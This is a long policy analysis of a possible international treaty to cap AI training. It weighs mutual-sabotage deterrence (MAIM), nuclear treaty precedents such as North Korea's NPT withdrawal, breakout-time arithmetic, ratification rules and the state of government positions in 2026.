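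The other main objection is that governments make mistakes. In August 1998, American missiles destroyed the Al-Shifa pharmaceutical factory in Sudan, which US officials believed was making an ingredient of the nerve agent VX. Their main physical evidence was a soil sample, and they never proved the claim. The factory had produced a large share of Sudan's medicines. A data centre could be just as easy to misjudge from outside, and the United States or China could retaliate much more forcefully than Sudan could. Katzke and Futerman point out that a limited, non-nuclear strike may be more tempting because the attacker expects it not to provoke full-scale retaliation. If that expectation were wrong, an attack on a data centre could lead to nuclear war.

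### Mutual Assured AI Malfunction

Some strategists think governments would threaten such attacks whether or not a treaty allowed them. In 2025 Dan Hendrycks of the Center for AI Safety, former Google chief executive Eric Schmidt and technology entrepreneur Alexandr Wang called this situation Mutual Assured AI Malfunction (MAIM). The name echoes mutual assured destruction, in which each nuclear power refrains from attacking because the other could destroy it in return. Under MAIM, each state would expect a rival with superintelligence either to dominate it or to lose control of the system. It would therefore sabotage the rival's project before completion. Because every state would know this, none would openly seek dominance.

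In *AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option*, Hendrycks and Khoja (2025) answer critics of deterrence. They propose that the main trigger for sabotage should be a state letting a huge fleet of AI systems design the next generation without human involvement. Responses would start mildly and become more severe if the project continued.

The threat works only if states can see what their rivals are doing. The political scientist Jason Ross Arnold argues in *Superintelligence Deterrence Has an Observability Problem* (AI Frontiers, 2025) that MAIM's proponents understate how hard this is. Hendrycks and Khoja reply that poor visibility would make any race to superintelligence dangerous, with or without MAIM. That is true, but it does not make the threat more reliable.

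*AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* (2025) notes that Mutual Assured AI Malfunction (MAIM) would require laboratories to be secure enough to keep out criminals and terrorists, yet open enough for rival governments to watch and sabotage. That would limit them to about SL3 on RAND's scale of security levels. A treaty that required SL5 to prevent theft would therefore weaken MAIM, unless inspectors did the monitoring that rivals would otherwise do by spying.

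Peter Wildeford and Oscar Delaney, two AI policy researchers, objected that it might be unclear who had carried out an attack. Hendrycks and Khoja answer that MAIM doesn't depend on retaliation, so sabotage can stop a project even if nobody knows who did it. But they also want early, mild sabotage to warn a rival that it has crossed a line. An unexplained breakdown wouldn't give that warning, and the victim might blame the wrong country. The saboteur would have to identify itself, at least in private, for the warning to work.

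Sabotage might also do too little damage. Developers regularly save copies of a model during training, so crashing a run would destroy only the work since the last copy. Stuxnet disabled about 1,000 centrifuges, but Iran replaced them within about a year. Repeated attacks would get harder as the victim improved its defences. *Against racing to AGI* (2025), which favours deterrence combined with cooperation, warns that if projects became able to withstand cyber-attacks and covert sabotage, only the threat of missiles would remain, and that this would be dangerously unstable.

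### Would the threat deter anyone?

Iskander Rehman and colleagues at RAND argue that a state loses its project whether it stops voluntarily or suffers an attack, so it might as well keep going. A simple calculation shows why this matters. Suppose stopping is worth 0 to a government, success is worth 10, and sabotage costs it *x* on top of the lost project. If *q* is the chance that sabotage succeeds, racing is the better choice when:

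10(1 − *q*) > *qx*

If *x*, the penalty beyond losing the project, is 0, racing is better unless sabotage is certain to work. If *x* is 5, the threat deters when *q*, the chance that sabotage works, is above two-thirds. Deterrence therefore needs an added penalty, such as sanctions or a long ban on buying chips, which a treaty could provide. Hendrycks and Khoja reply that MAIM would be useful even if it failed to stop a determined state, because the state would have to spend money on defences and might choose safer research methods.

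In *Promoting Stability on the Path to Superintelligence*, Mazarr doubts that the threat is believable. He argues that neither the United States nor China could hit hundreds of AI-related targets in the other's homeland without nuclear weapons. He also thinks superintelligence will arrive through many small, uneven steps, so there may never be an obvious moment to attack. Each side would grow more suspicious of the other while watching for a danger that neither could define.

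Hendrycks and Khoja point out that deterrence can work without precisely defined red lines. American generals have suggested that a sufficiently destructive cyber-attack on critical infrastructure could bring a nuclear response, without saying how destructive it would have to be. But an attack on a power grid is obvious once it happens, whereas dangerous AI research may look much like ordinary research. David Abecassis, who co-wrote the MIRI draft, also argues that once AI systems began improving themselves, rivals might have only days or weeks to respond, while Hendrycks and Khoja say most projections give them months or years. If Abecassis is right, MAIM would need a much earlier trigger.

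Mazarr proposes that the United States and China promise not to attack each other's AI projects, while still hiding, dispersing and hardening their own infrastructure in case of an attack. *The AGI Rideout Strategy for Reducing Strategic Risk and Promoting Stability* (Frelinger and Mueller, 2026) also relies on resilience, to deter conflict without disrupting American progress. Such measures would make a first strike less attractive, but they conflict with the MIRI draft, which gathers chips into fewer sites and bans deliberate concealment. A government that wants a treaty later should therefore be careful about dispersing its chips now.

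MAIM works better as support for a treaty than as a substitute for one. Hendrycks and Khoja themselves see it as a way to hold off superintelligence for some years until states can build a more stable system with verification and enforcement. Fear of sabotage could push the United States and China to negotiate. The threat of sabotage would also remain as a backstop to any treaty, because each country could veto formal action against itself. But the threat alone gives nobody a right to inspect, and most countries have no realistic means of sabotaging an American or Chinese project.

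### North Korea

North Korea joined the NPT in 1985, but its safeguards agreement took effect only in April 1992. It declared that it had separated about 90 grams of plutonium from reactor fuel once, in 1990. IAEA inspectors tested this claim by analysing samples from the plant. One form of plutonium slowly decays into the element americium, so the proportion of americium shows how long ago the plutonium was purified. The samples indicated that North Korea had purified plutonium at least three times, in 1989, 1990 and 1991, and had probably made more than it declared.

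American satellite photographs also showed two sites that seemed to hold undeclared nuclear waste. In February 1993 the IAEA asked for a special inspection of both, and North Korea refused. On 12 March it announced it would leave the NPT. On 1 April, 51 days after the request, the IAEA's Board found North Korea in breach of its safeguards agreement and reported it to the Security Council. The Council asked North Korea to reconsider withdrawing but imposed no sanctions. After talks with the United States, North Korea suspended its withdrawal on 11 June, one day before it would have taken effect.

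A worse crisis followed in 1994, when North Korea unloaded the fuel from its reactor in a way that destroyed much of the evidence of past plutonium production. The US government considered bombing the site but feared a war in which North Korean artillery could shell Seoul. Instead, it negotiated the Agreed Framework that October. North Korea froze its reactor and plutonium plant, and IAEA inspectors monitored the freeze. In return, it was to receive two reactors less suited to making weapons material and 500,000 tonnes of fuel oil a year. It did not have to account for its earlier plutonium until much of the first new reactor was complete, and construction never got that far.

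The freeze kept about 8,000 used fuel rods under seal for eight years. In October 2002, American officials said that North Korea had admitted to a secret uranium enrichment programme, which it later denied. The United States and its partners stopped supplying oil. In December, North Korea removed the seals and cameras and expelled the inspectors.

Article X of the NPT lets a member leave if "extraordinary events" have endangered its supreme interests. The member must give three months' notice, with reasons, to all other members and the Security Council. On 10 January 2003 North Korea said its withdrawal would take effect the next day, because it had already served all but one day of its notice in 1993. NPT members have never agreed on whether this was valid. The IAEA's Board reported the case to the Security Council again in February. The Council met on 9 April but took no action, mainly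 because China objected.

North Korea later said it had extracted the plutonium from the 8,000 rods. Outside experts estimated the amount at around 25 kg, roughly three times what the IAEA calls a "significant quantity". North Korea tested a nuclear device on 9 October 2006, more than three and a half years after announcing its withdrawal.

The Security Council took five days to respond. It unanimously passed Resolution 1718, which banned trade with North Korea in major weapons and in nuclear and missile goods, banned luxury goods exports to the country, and froze assets linked to its weapons programmes. The resolution did not authorise force. North Korea has since carried out five more nuclear tests. In March 2024 Russia vetoed the renewal of the expert panel that monitored the sanctions, and the panel closed the next month.

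Inspectors found the discrepancy in North Korea's plutonium declaration 14 years before its first nuclear test, so detection was not the main failure. The permanent members agreed on sanctions only after North Korea had a bomb, when sanctions could only punish it. The Agreed Framework was more useful than its collapse suggests, since North Korea made no bombs from the spent fuel it covered while it lasted. But North Korea kept both the fuel and the reprocessing plant, so it could restart within weeks of expelling the inspectors.

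Scher and colleagues cite Resolution 1718 as a precedent for acting against a state that has left a treaty. It is a good precedent for sanctions by the Security Council, but not for an attack by one country on its own authority.

### Leaving an AI agreement

The MIRI draft uses almost the same grounds for withdrawal as the NPT but requires 12 months' notice, compared with three months under the NPT and 90 days under the CWC. During that year, the departing country would have to move its large chip clusters and advanced chipmaking equipment to places the Executive Council approved, or make them permanently unusable. After leaving, it could still face protective actions.

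This goes further than any withdrawal clause Scher and colleagues found in earlier treaties. It would address the problem with North Korea, which left with everything it needed for a bomb. It might work for a small country that rented most of its computing from abroad, but the United States or China seems unlikely to dismantle its largest data centres to comply with a treaty it was leaving. The draft also does not specify whether a departing council member would keep its veto during the notice period.

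Scher and colleagues mention ways to make the clause self-enforcing but leave them out of their draft. The United States and China could install switches that let each permanently disable the other's clusters, or they could place important data centres in third countries. Another option is to build chips that stop working unless several governments regularly renew their licences. If licences lasted a week, a country that expelled the inspectors just after a renewal could complete about a quarter of a 29-day training run, assuming it could not break the locks. If the full run used 10²⁶ FLOP, that quarter would still be about 24 times the draft's training limit. To keep a cluster of that size below the limit, licences would have to expire within a few hours.

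### Response time against breakout time

Breakout time is how long a violator needs to reach the forbidden result after it stops complying. With 100,000 H100s, a run of 10²⁶ FLOP would take about 29 days. The timetable below assumes that another government raises the alarm on the first day and that nobody obstructs the process. The MIRI draft sets no time limits for the inspection or its report, so the timetable uses those from the CWC.

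| Event | Day |
|---|---|
| The training run starts, and another government asks about it | 0 |
| The accused government acknowledges the question | 1.5 |
| It gives an explanation | 5 |
| Inspectors enter, if the council approves at once | 6 |
| Inspectors leave, after the CWC's limit of 84 hours | 9.5 |
| The training run finishes | 29 |
| Inspectors deliver their final report, at the CWC's limit of 30 days after the visit | 39.5 |
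| Sanctions begin, if the Security Council acts as fast as it did in 2006 | 44.5 |

Even in this favourable case, the final report would arrive ten days too late. The CWC also requires a preliminary report within 72 hours of the inspectors' return, which would be about day 13 if travel took no time. If the council could act on that report, other governments could notice the run as late as day 16 and still stop it. Past cases have moved much more slowly. In North Korea's case, 51 days passed between the IAEA's request and its finding, long enough for one complete run and most of another. The MIRI draft's notice period for withdrawal would be long enough for 12 runs.

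The same cluster could finish a run of 10²⁴ FLOP in about seven hours, too quickly for any diplomatic procedure to stop it. Only inspectors or monitoring equipment already at the site could stop the run in time. If the cluster were hidden, governments could still respond afterwards by seizing the chips before the violator used them for a larger run.

### What members must settle in advance

Governments will not have time to negotiate the rules during a 29-day run, so the treaty should settle several things beforehand:

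- The council should have a short deadline, perhaps 24 hours, to block an inspection. If it did not, the inspection would go ahead, as under the CWC.
- If a supervised site shut out its inspectors, its chips should go off automatically and stay off until the council agreed to restart them. A veto would then prolong the suspension instead of preventing it.
- The treaty should name the people who decide whether a violation has happened, and let them act on a preliminary report.
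- Each member should already have a law that imposes an agreed set of sanctions as soon as they make that finding.
- Any automatic shut-off or chip licence has to be in place before a dispute begins, since a country that is about to cheat will not install one.

The snapback procedure in the 2015 nuclear agreement with Iran reversed the veto in a similar way. If one of the other parties complained of serious violations, UN sanctions would return after 30 days unless the Security Council voted to keep them lifted, and any permanent member could veto that vote. Britain, France and Germany started this process in August 2025. For AI the waiting period would have to be much shorter, because the training run lasts only 29 days.

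Force is the only response that should never be automatic, because a false alarm could then start a war. Governments can still agree in advance on what evidence they would need before using force, which targets they would never attack, and what message they would send when an operation began, so that the other side does not mistake a strike on one data centre for the start of a larger attack.

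## Bringing states in and choosing the order of steps

None of these rules would apply until the treaty took effect, so its drafters have to decide which countries must join before it does. The treaty may never take effect if they wait for every country, but if they go ahead without one that can build superintelligence, that country could keep developing it while the others hold back.

### Who has to join

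Countries matter to an AI treaty for different reasons, and the United States matters for nearly all of them.

| What a country controls | Main examples | What could happen if it stayed out |
|---|---|---|
| Frontier developers | United States, China | It could build a superintelligence while members held back |
| Chips, or the machines that make them | Taiwan, South Korea, Japan, Netherlands, United States | It could supply other countries outside the treaty |
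| Large data centres | United States, China, United Arab Emirates, Malaysia | Developers could move their training runs there |
| None of these | Most countries | Little at first, but it could later host a hidden cluster |

The United States and China have to be members from the start. Scher and colleagues think that even if both stopped development, the next closest developer would probably catch up within a couple of years. The founders would therefore have about two years to bring in the chip suppliers and the main data-centre hosts. Scher and colleagues expect nearly every other country to follow, partly because of American and Chinese influence and partly because members would gain security and access to AI infrastructure. They may be too optimistic, since North Korea kept its nuclear weapons even after the United States and China both voted for sanctions on it in 2006.

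### When the treaty should take effect

The Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty (CTBT) of 1996 shows the risk of making a treaty's entry into force depend on too many named countries. It bans all nuclear explosions, but takes effect only when 44 listed countries, which had nuclear reactors and took part in the final negotiations, have ratified it. Nearly 180 countries have ratified the treaty, yet after 30 years it is still not in force because it lacks ratifications from nine of the 44. India, Pakistan and North Korea never signed. The United States, China, Egypt, Iran and Israel signed but did not ratify, and Russia withdrew its ratification in 2023.

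India had said before the vote that it would not sign, and it objected to being on the list. The rule gave every named country a veto, and each could wait for the others. The US Senate rejected the treaty in 1999 by 51 votes to 48.

The test-ban treaty has still been useful. A preparatory commission in Vienna has built most of the 337 planned monitoring stations and laboratories, and its network detected all six North Korean tests. But the commission can't send inspectors to a suspected test site until the treaty takes effect.

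The Chemical Weapons Convention needed only 65 ratifications, from any countries, to take effect. Hungary supplied the 65th in October 1996, which guaranteed that the treaty would start the following April. The United States ratified it four days before it took effect, partly because staying out would have meant trade restrictions on its chemical companies and no seat on the treaty's council. But a threshold that any countries can meet doesn't always create such pressure. The Treaty on the Prohibition of Nuclear Weapons took effect in 2021 after 50 ratifications, and none of the nine countries with nuclear weapons has joined.

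The Montreal Protocol used a third method. It needed 11 ratifications from countries that together accounted for two-thirds of the world's use of the chemicals it controlled, and it took effect within 16 months. The Kyoto Protocol on climate change had a similar rule, requiring ratification by countries that accounted for 55% of the industrialised world's carbon dioxide emissions in 1990. The United States accounted for 36%, and its refusal to ratify left countries with 64%, so Russia, with 17%, could block the treaty alone. Russia delayed ratification until 2004 and obtained European support for joining the World Trade Organization.

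An AI treaty could use shares of computing power instead of emissions. In 2025 the research group Epoch AI published data on about 500 large AI clusters, in which the United States had about 75% of the computing power and China 15%. On those figures, a rule requiring members to hold 90% of computing power would need both countries to join, and no other country could block the treaty. However, the data covered only a fraction of the world's chips, and governments would argue over the shares as chips moved.

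The list of ratifying states would be simpler if it named only the United States and China. Taiwan could not be on the list anyway, so its factories would need a separate inspection agreement. Because ratification could take years, the technical body should start counting chips as soon as governments sign, much as the Vienna commission started building its network.

### Why many states think the NPT's bargain was broken

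The NPT, which offered states technology and disarmament in return for giving up the bomb, originally ran for 25 years. In 1995 its members extended it indefinitely, after the nuclear powers had renewed their promise to disarm and members had agreed to work towards a Middle East free of weapons of mass destruction. In 2000 they agreed on 13 steps towards disarmament, starting with bringing the test-ban treaty into force. That treaty is still not in force, and the Middle East zone has not been established.

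The world had about 70,000 nuclear warheads in the mid-1980s and has about 12,000 now. Nearly all the cuts were American and Russian, and both countries are modernising the weapons they kept. China has nearly doubled its arsenal since 2020. With New START gone, states without nuclear weapons have good reason to doubt that the leading powers are still moving towards disarmament.

Many states are also dissatisfied with how the Non-Proliferation Treaty's promise of nuclear technology has been kept. Members that accepted full inspections still face restrictions on buying enrichment equipment, while India got access to nuclear trade in 2008 without joining, which some members saw as a reward for staying out. In 2017, 122 countries voted for a separate treaty banning nuclear weapons, partly out of frustration that the nuclear powers had not disarmed.

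Members without nuclear weapons lost most of their leverage when they made the NPT permanent, because they could no longer threaten to let it expire. Countries joining an AI treaty might prefer a fixed term, with renewal depending on whether the leading powers had kept their promises. But a fixed term would give a country that wanted to leave an easy way out, so the limits on training should stay in force while members negotiate renewal.

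### What an AI treaty could offer

The MIRI draft is fairer than the NPT in one respect, because the United States and China would face the same training limits as everyone else from the start, though they would still keep the strongest existing models. The Tribune's *AI rules cannot be a US-China duopoly* (2026) notes India's long-standing argument that AI governance must not freeze the gap between countries' capabilities. A country with no frontier developer would want something in return for accepting that gap.

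Access to existing models would be the cheapest benefit to provide, since the developer has already paid to train them. Hospitals, schools and companies in member countries could use them at a regulated price. The agreement would need written rules on when a supplier could withdraw access, as the United States did with two Anthropic models in June 2026.

Computing power would be more expensive. If the world had 10 million H100-equivalents and members set aside 1% of them for 150 poorer countries, each country would get about 670 chips. At 40% of their rated speed, they could complete a run of 10²⁴ FLOP in about 44 days. Providing the computing power from supervised data centres would be safer than shipping the chips, though some countries would object that they still depended on someone else's equipment.

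Help with testing would let governments judge models for themselves. Zambia's abstention in a UN committee vote on AI in November suggests why this matters. According to EconoTimes' *UN committee approves AI governance draft after divided vote* (2026), Zambia was concerned that developing countries had no secured funding to participate meaningfully in the next UN dialogue on AI. Training places and paid posts at the oversight body would help these countries more than conference invitations.

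Security guarantees are the hardest to make credible. In 1994 Ukraine agreed to give up the Soviet nuclear weapons on its territory, and Russia, the United States and Britain promised to respect its borders, but Russia seized Crimea 20 years later. An AI treaty could offer something more practical, such as early warning of software flaws and help repairing networks after an AI-assisted attack. Because countries would receive this help regularly, they could see whether members were keeping their word.

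The Montreal Protocol suggests that such benefits can persuade important countries to join. China and India had stayed out, partly because of the cost of replacing the banned chemicals. In 1990 members created a $160 million fund for developing countries, which would rise to $240 million if China and India joined. Both did within about two years. A fund for AI would have to pay for a much more valuable technology, but the same approach could work for countries that mainly want to use AI. Such a fund would do little to persuade a country that hoped to build a superintelligence.

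### Where governments stand in December 2026

The 22 leaders behind the President of the Republic of Finland's call of 21 September made three requests:

- Companies should adopt transparent safety protocols, including mandatory testing before release, and give independent evaluators enough access to assess the risks.
- Governments should coordinate standards, share reports of serious incidents, and give every region access to expertise and trusted evaluation.
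- UN members should explore an institution that could set standards, enable verification and convene states when models cross capability thresholds.

The first signatories represented 20 countries and the European Commission. By late October, nine more countries had signed, according to The Independent Singapore's *AI incident reporting is one way for countries to strengthen safety cooperation*. The United States and China still had not. Hindustan Times reported that Britain and France were also missing at the launch, and The Tribune adds India, Japan and South Korea. The signatories include the Netherlands, where ASML makes its machines, and the United Arab Emirates, which hosts large data centres. But none of the first 20 countries is home to a leading frontier developer, so they could not stop the race even if they all agreed.

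The UN has not yet created the institution or begun negotiating one. In late November, a General Assembly committee approved a Russian draft resolution on civilian AI by 79 votes to 57. EconoTimes, citing the UN, reports 47 abstentions, while Kommersant reports 42. The draft supports the existing scientific panel and global dialogue, and would affirm the UN's role in discussing AI for development. The full Assembly is due to consider it in December.

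That vote is a poor guide to who would support an inspectorate. TASS reported that China, India and Brazil voted in favour, but the draft would not bind them to any limit. Norway, which helped launch the leaders' call, voted against the draft. Canada said its objections were mainly procedural, and the European Union complained that the draft tried to influence a separate UN process before discussions had properly begun. Russia's deputy ambassador, Dmitry Chumakov, said the text was meant to stop a few companies and states from monopolising AI.

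France has gathered a smaller group of six governments and ten companies behind its Paris Call of 9 November, according to BetaKit's *Government of Canada signs international declaration on AI safety and security*. The companies, which include OpenAI and Anthropic but not Google or Meta, promise to allow some independent testing and to shut down systems that go wrong. Libnanews' *International security of the AI* (2026) notes that the French announcement gave no timetable or penalties. *AI firms sign Macron’s Paris Call* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that the French safety group CeSIA says the call lacks enforcement power.

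More than 80 countries, including the United States and China, have endorsed the Delhi Declaration, which followed India's AI Impact Summit in February 2026. It encourages wider access to AI, training for workers and trustworthy systems. But it is not binding and sets no limits, so its broad support mostly suggests that governments will sign a text that commits them to little.

President Trump's position has hardened since then. VOA reports that he opposes "any form of globalist regulation" of superintelligence, though he also told the November summit in Shenzhen that the technology has "some bad elements" and needs watching. Before his September meeting with Xi, he had written that he wanted to leave the subject exactly where it was.

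China's statements are more favourable to international rules. Rediff's *Humans Will Always Control AI In Military Situations* (2026) quotes Xi as telling Trump that the two countries should "ensure that AI remains under human control". At the Security Council in September, China's ambassador, Fu Cong, accused some major powers of trying to preserve their technological lead through monopoly. But China has not signed the leaders' call or publicly offered to cap its own training runs. It gives up little by supporting regulation while the United States refuses to negotiate.

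Other governments worry that the two countries will decide everything between themselves. The Tribune complains that the rest of the world cannot check what they agree through their dialogue and incident channel. It argues that talks about avoiding accidents could gradually become talks about rules for everyone, and it wants India to help define "incident" and "capability threshold" before that happens. The complaint is fair, but a treaty has to start with the two countries that could break it most easily. Other members could reasonably insist on seeing the text of any agreement and having their own experts join the technical work.

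### Is a treaty realistic?

A binding treaty to limit AI is very unlikely for now. The US government opposes one, and a treaty needs approval from two-thirds of the senators voting, or 67 if everyone votes. The Republicans lost ground in the November midterm elections, and VOA quotes Democratic representative Yassamin Ansari calling for an urgent pause and a ban on superintelligence, but a treaty would still need support from both parties. Scher and colleagues judged in 2025 that neither the United States nor China was worried enough to agree to a halt.

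Some critics would therefore put national law first. cash.ch's *Staatschefs fordern strenge Kontrolle hochentwickelter KI* quotes Matthias Spielkamp of AlgorithmWatch, a German civil rights group, who says a world treaty would take years while companies carried on. He would enforce existing laws on AI and computer hacking, with prison sentences for executives. Aguirre (2026), in *Statement*, asks every country to require licences before development and release, and to bar companies from its market if they do not meet basic safety rules. National laws could take effect much sooner than a treaty and would later help to carry one out, but alone they would not restrain a government that wanted its own companies to race.

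Preparing for an agreement can be worthwhile even if it is unlikely today. In 1976 governments set up a group of scientists in Geneva to study how to detect nuclear tests with seismographs. The group held its first worldwide trial in 1984, when a complete test ban seemed unlikely. By the time negotiations began in 1994, the scientists had tested much of the monitoring system, and diplomats finished the treaty in under three years.

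More than 1,100 employees of AI companies, including Anthropic's chief executive and OpenAI's chief scientist, have asked the US government to support similar work on AI. Their statement, described in Business Standard's *Why over 1000 AI researchers want governments ready to slow AI progress*, asks for technical and political tools that would let governments slow the automation of AI research if they had to, but it does not ask for a pause. Companies have an interest in asking for tools instead of immediate limits, but the tools are necessary either way. Tamper-resistant chips would take years to develop, so a government that waited until a crisis to begin would not have them in time.

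Political will can also appear suddenly. Governments adopted the convention on reporting nuclear accidents five months after Chernobyl. But that agreement was narrow and had no inspectors, and a crisis in AI might leave time only to adopt whatever text had already been drafted.

### A slower path: shared tests and incident reports

The least controversial first step is for governments to test models together and tell one another about accidents. Treasury Secretary Bessent expected the United States and China to exchange best practices for testing models before release, according to HeadTopics' *Scott Bessent Previews US-China AI Dialogue Ahead of Shenzhen Talks* (2026). An international network of government AI institutes has already run joint tests. The network includes the American and British institutes but no Chinese one.

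Singapore's prime minister, Lawrence Wong, suggests a trial programme for sharing reports of incidents, including near misses, and compares it to aviation. Since 1976, American pilots have been able to report their own mistakes to NASA confidentially, with some protection from penalties. AI developers might report more if they had similar protection, though it should not cover deliberate violations.

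In October, about 400 scientists, including Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, asked for an international body to set standards for containing AI systems capable of hacking and to keep a register of serious incidents. Report.az's *Scientists call for international body to oversee advanced AI* (2026) says they also want developers to keep such models disconnected from outside networks at first. The European Union's technology chief, Henna Virkkunen, said the bloc's AI Act was sufficient to deal with rogue systems. It could be sufficient for models sold in Europe, but it can't contain a model in an American or Chinese laboratory.

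Shared tests and reports would let governments practice working together without having to give up an advantage. They could also reveal dangers early enough to change leaders' minds. But no one would have to stop a dangerous project, and each participant could choose what to disclose. If governments did nothing else for several years, the number of unregistered chips would keep growing.

### The staged plan

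Scher and colleagues would also begin with transparency and confidence-building measures, then add more demanding duties as political will grew. They point out that arms control has usually developed this way. The table lists the main measures in their draft in one possible order, with tests and incident reports as the first stage.

| Stage | What members would do | Evidence that would justify the next stage | Cost of waiting at this stage |
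|---|---|---|---|
| Openness | Share tests and incident reports; announce the largest training runs; preserve chip sales records | Testers in different countries reach the same verdict on a model; governments report incidents that embarrass them | Unregistered chips spread, and governments may build secret sites |
| Counting | Register chips, track new ones from the factory and hold trial inspections | Inspectors find clusters that members have hidden as a test; missing chips could not complete a run above the planned cap within a month | Developers keep training larger models, which others could steal |
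| First cap | Ban runs above 10²⁶ FLOP and keep inspectors at the largest sites | Monitors catch staged violations, and chip accounts become accurate enough for a lower cap | Better methods produce more capable models below the cap |
| Full agreement | Lower the cap to 10²⁴ FLOP, restrict research and move chips to supervised sites | For lifting the limits: alignment methods with years of success, expert agreement that they work, and strong controls on misuse | People go without useful AI, and the incentive to cheat grows |

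Starting with a training cap of 10²⁶ FLOP would let inspectors tolerate much larger gaps in their records of chips than a cap of 10²⁴ would. But any dangerous model trained before the cap was lowered would still exist afterwards, so governments would have to control its use as well as limit new training.

The cost of waiting can be estimated roughly. Suppose the stock of chips doubles every year and the computing needed for a given capability falls by a factor of three. What a hidden 1% of the chips could achieve in a given time would then grow sixfold each year. Today, 1% of 10 million H100-equivalents could finish a run of 10²⁶ FLOP in about 29 days. After two years, the missing 1% could produce an equally capable model in:

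29 days ÷ 6² ≈ 0.8 days, or about 20 hours

Inspectors who could have caught the project in its second week would now have less than a day to catch it. This is a reason to count chips during the first stage instead of waiting for shared tests to build trust. Counting doesn't require anyone to stop training, and sales records become harder to reconstruct as chips change hands. A cap is less urgent, because governments could impose one fairly quickly once they knew where the chips were.

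A staged agreement can also stall after an early stage. The partial test ban of 1963 moved American, Soviet and British explosions underground. This ended most of the fallout and much of the public pressure for a full ban, which took another 33 years to negotiate. The United States carried out more nuclear tests after 1963 than before. An AI treaty should therefore set a date for each decision, perhaps every 12 months, and start the next stage automatically unless members vote to delay it.

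No stage should require proof that AI has already caused a disaster, because waiting for proof of danger could mean acting too late. Waiting for evidence that inspections work makes sense, since a cap nobody can check might restrain only honest countries. But if AI systems began doing most of the work of AI research, for example, members should be able to go straight to a temporary cap and improve the inspections while it was in force.

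The G20, which Britain will lead in 2027, could be a useful place to start a pilot. Its members include the United States, China, India, Japan and South Korea, and Libnanews reports that Prime Minister Andy Burnham has said he will put AI at the forefront of its discussions. Taiwan is not a member, and the Netherlands belongs only through the European Union, so a chip register would need separate arrangements with both, but a pilot on incident reports could start without them.
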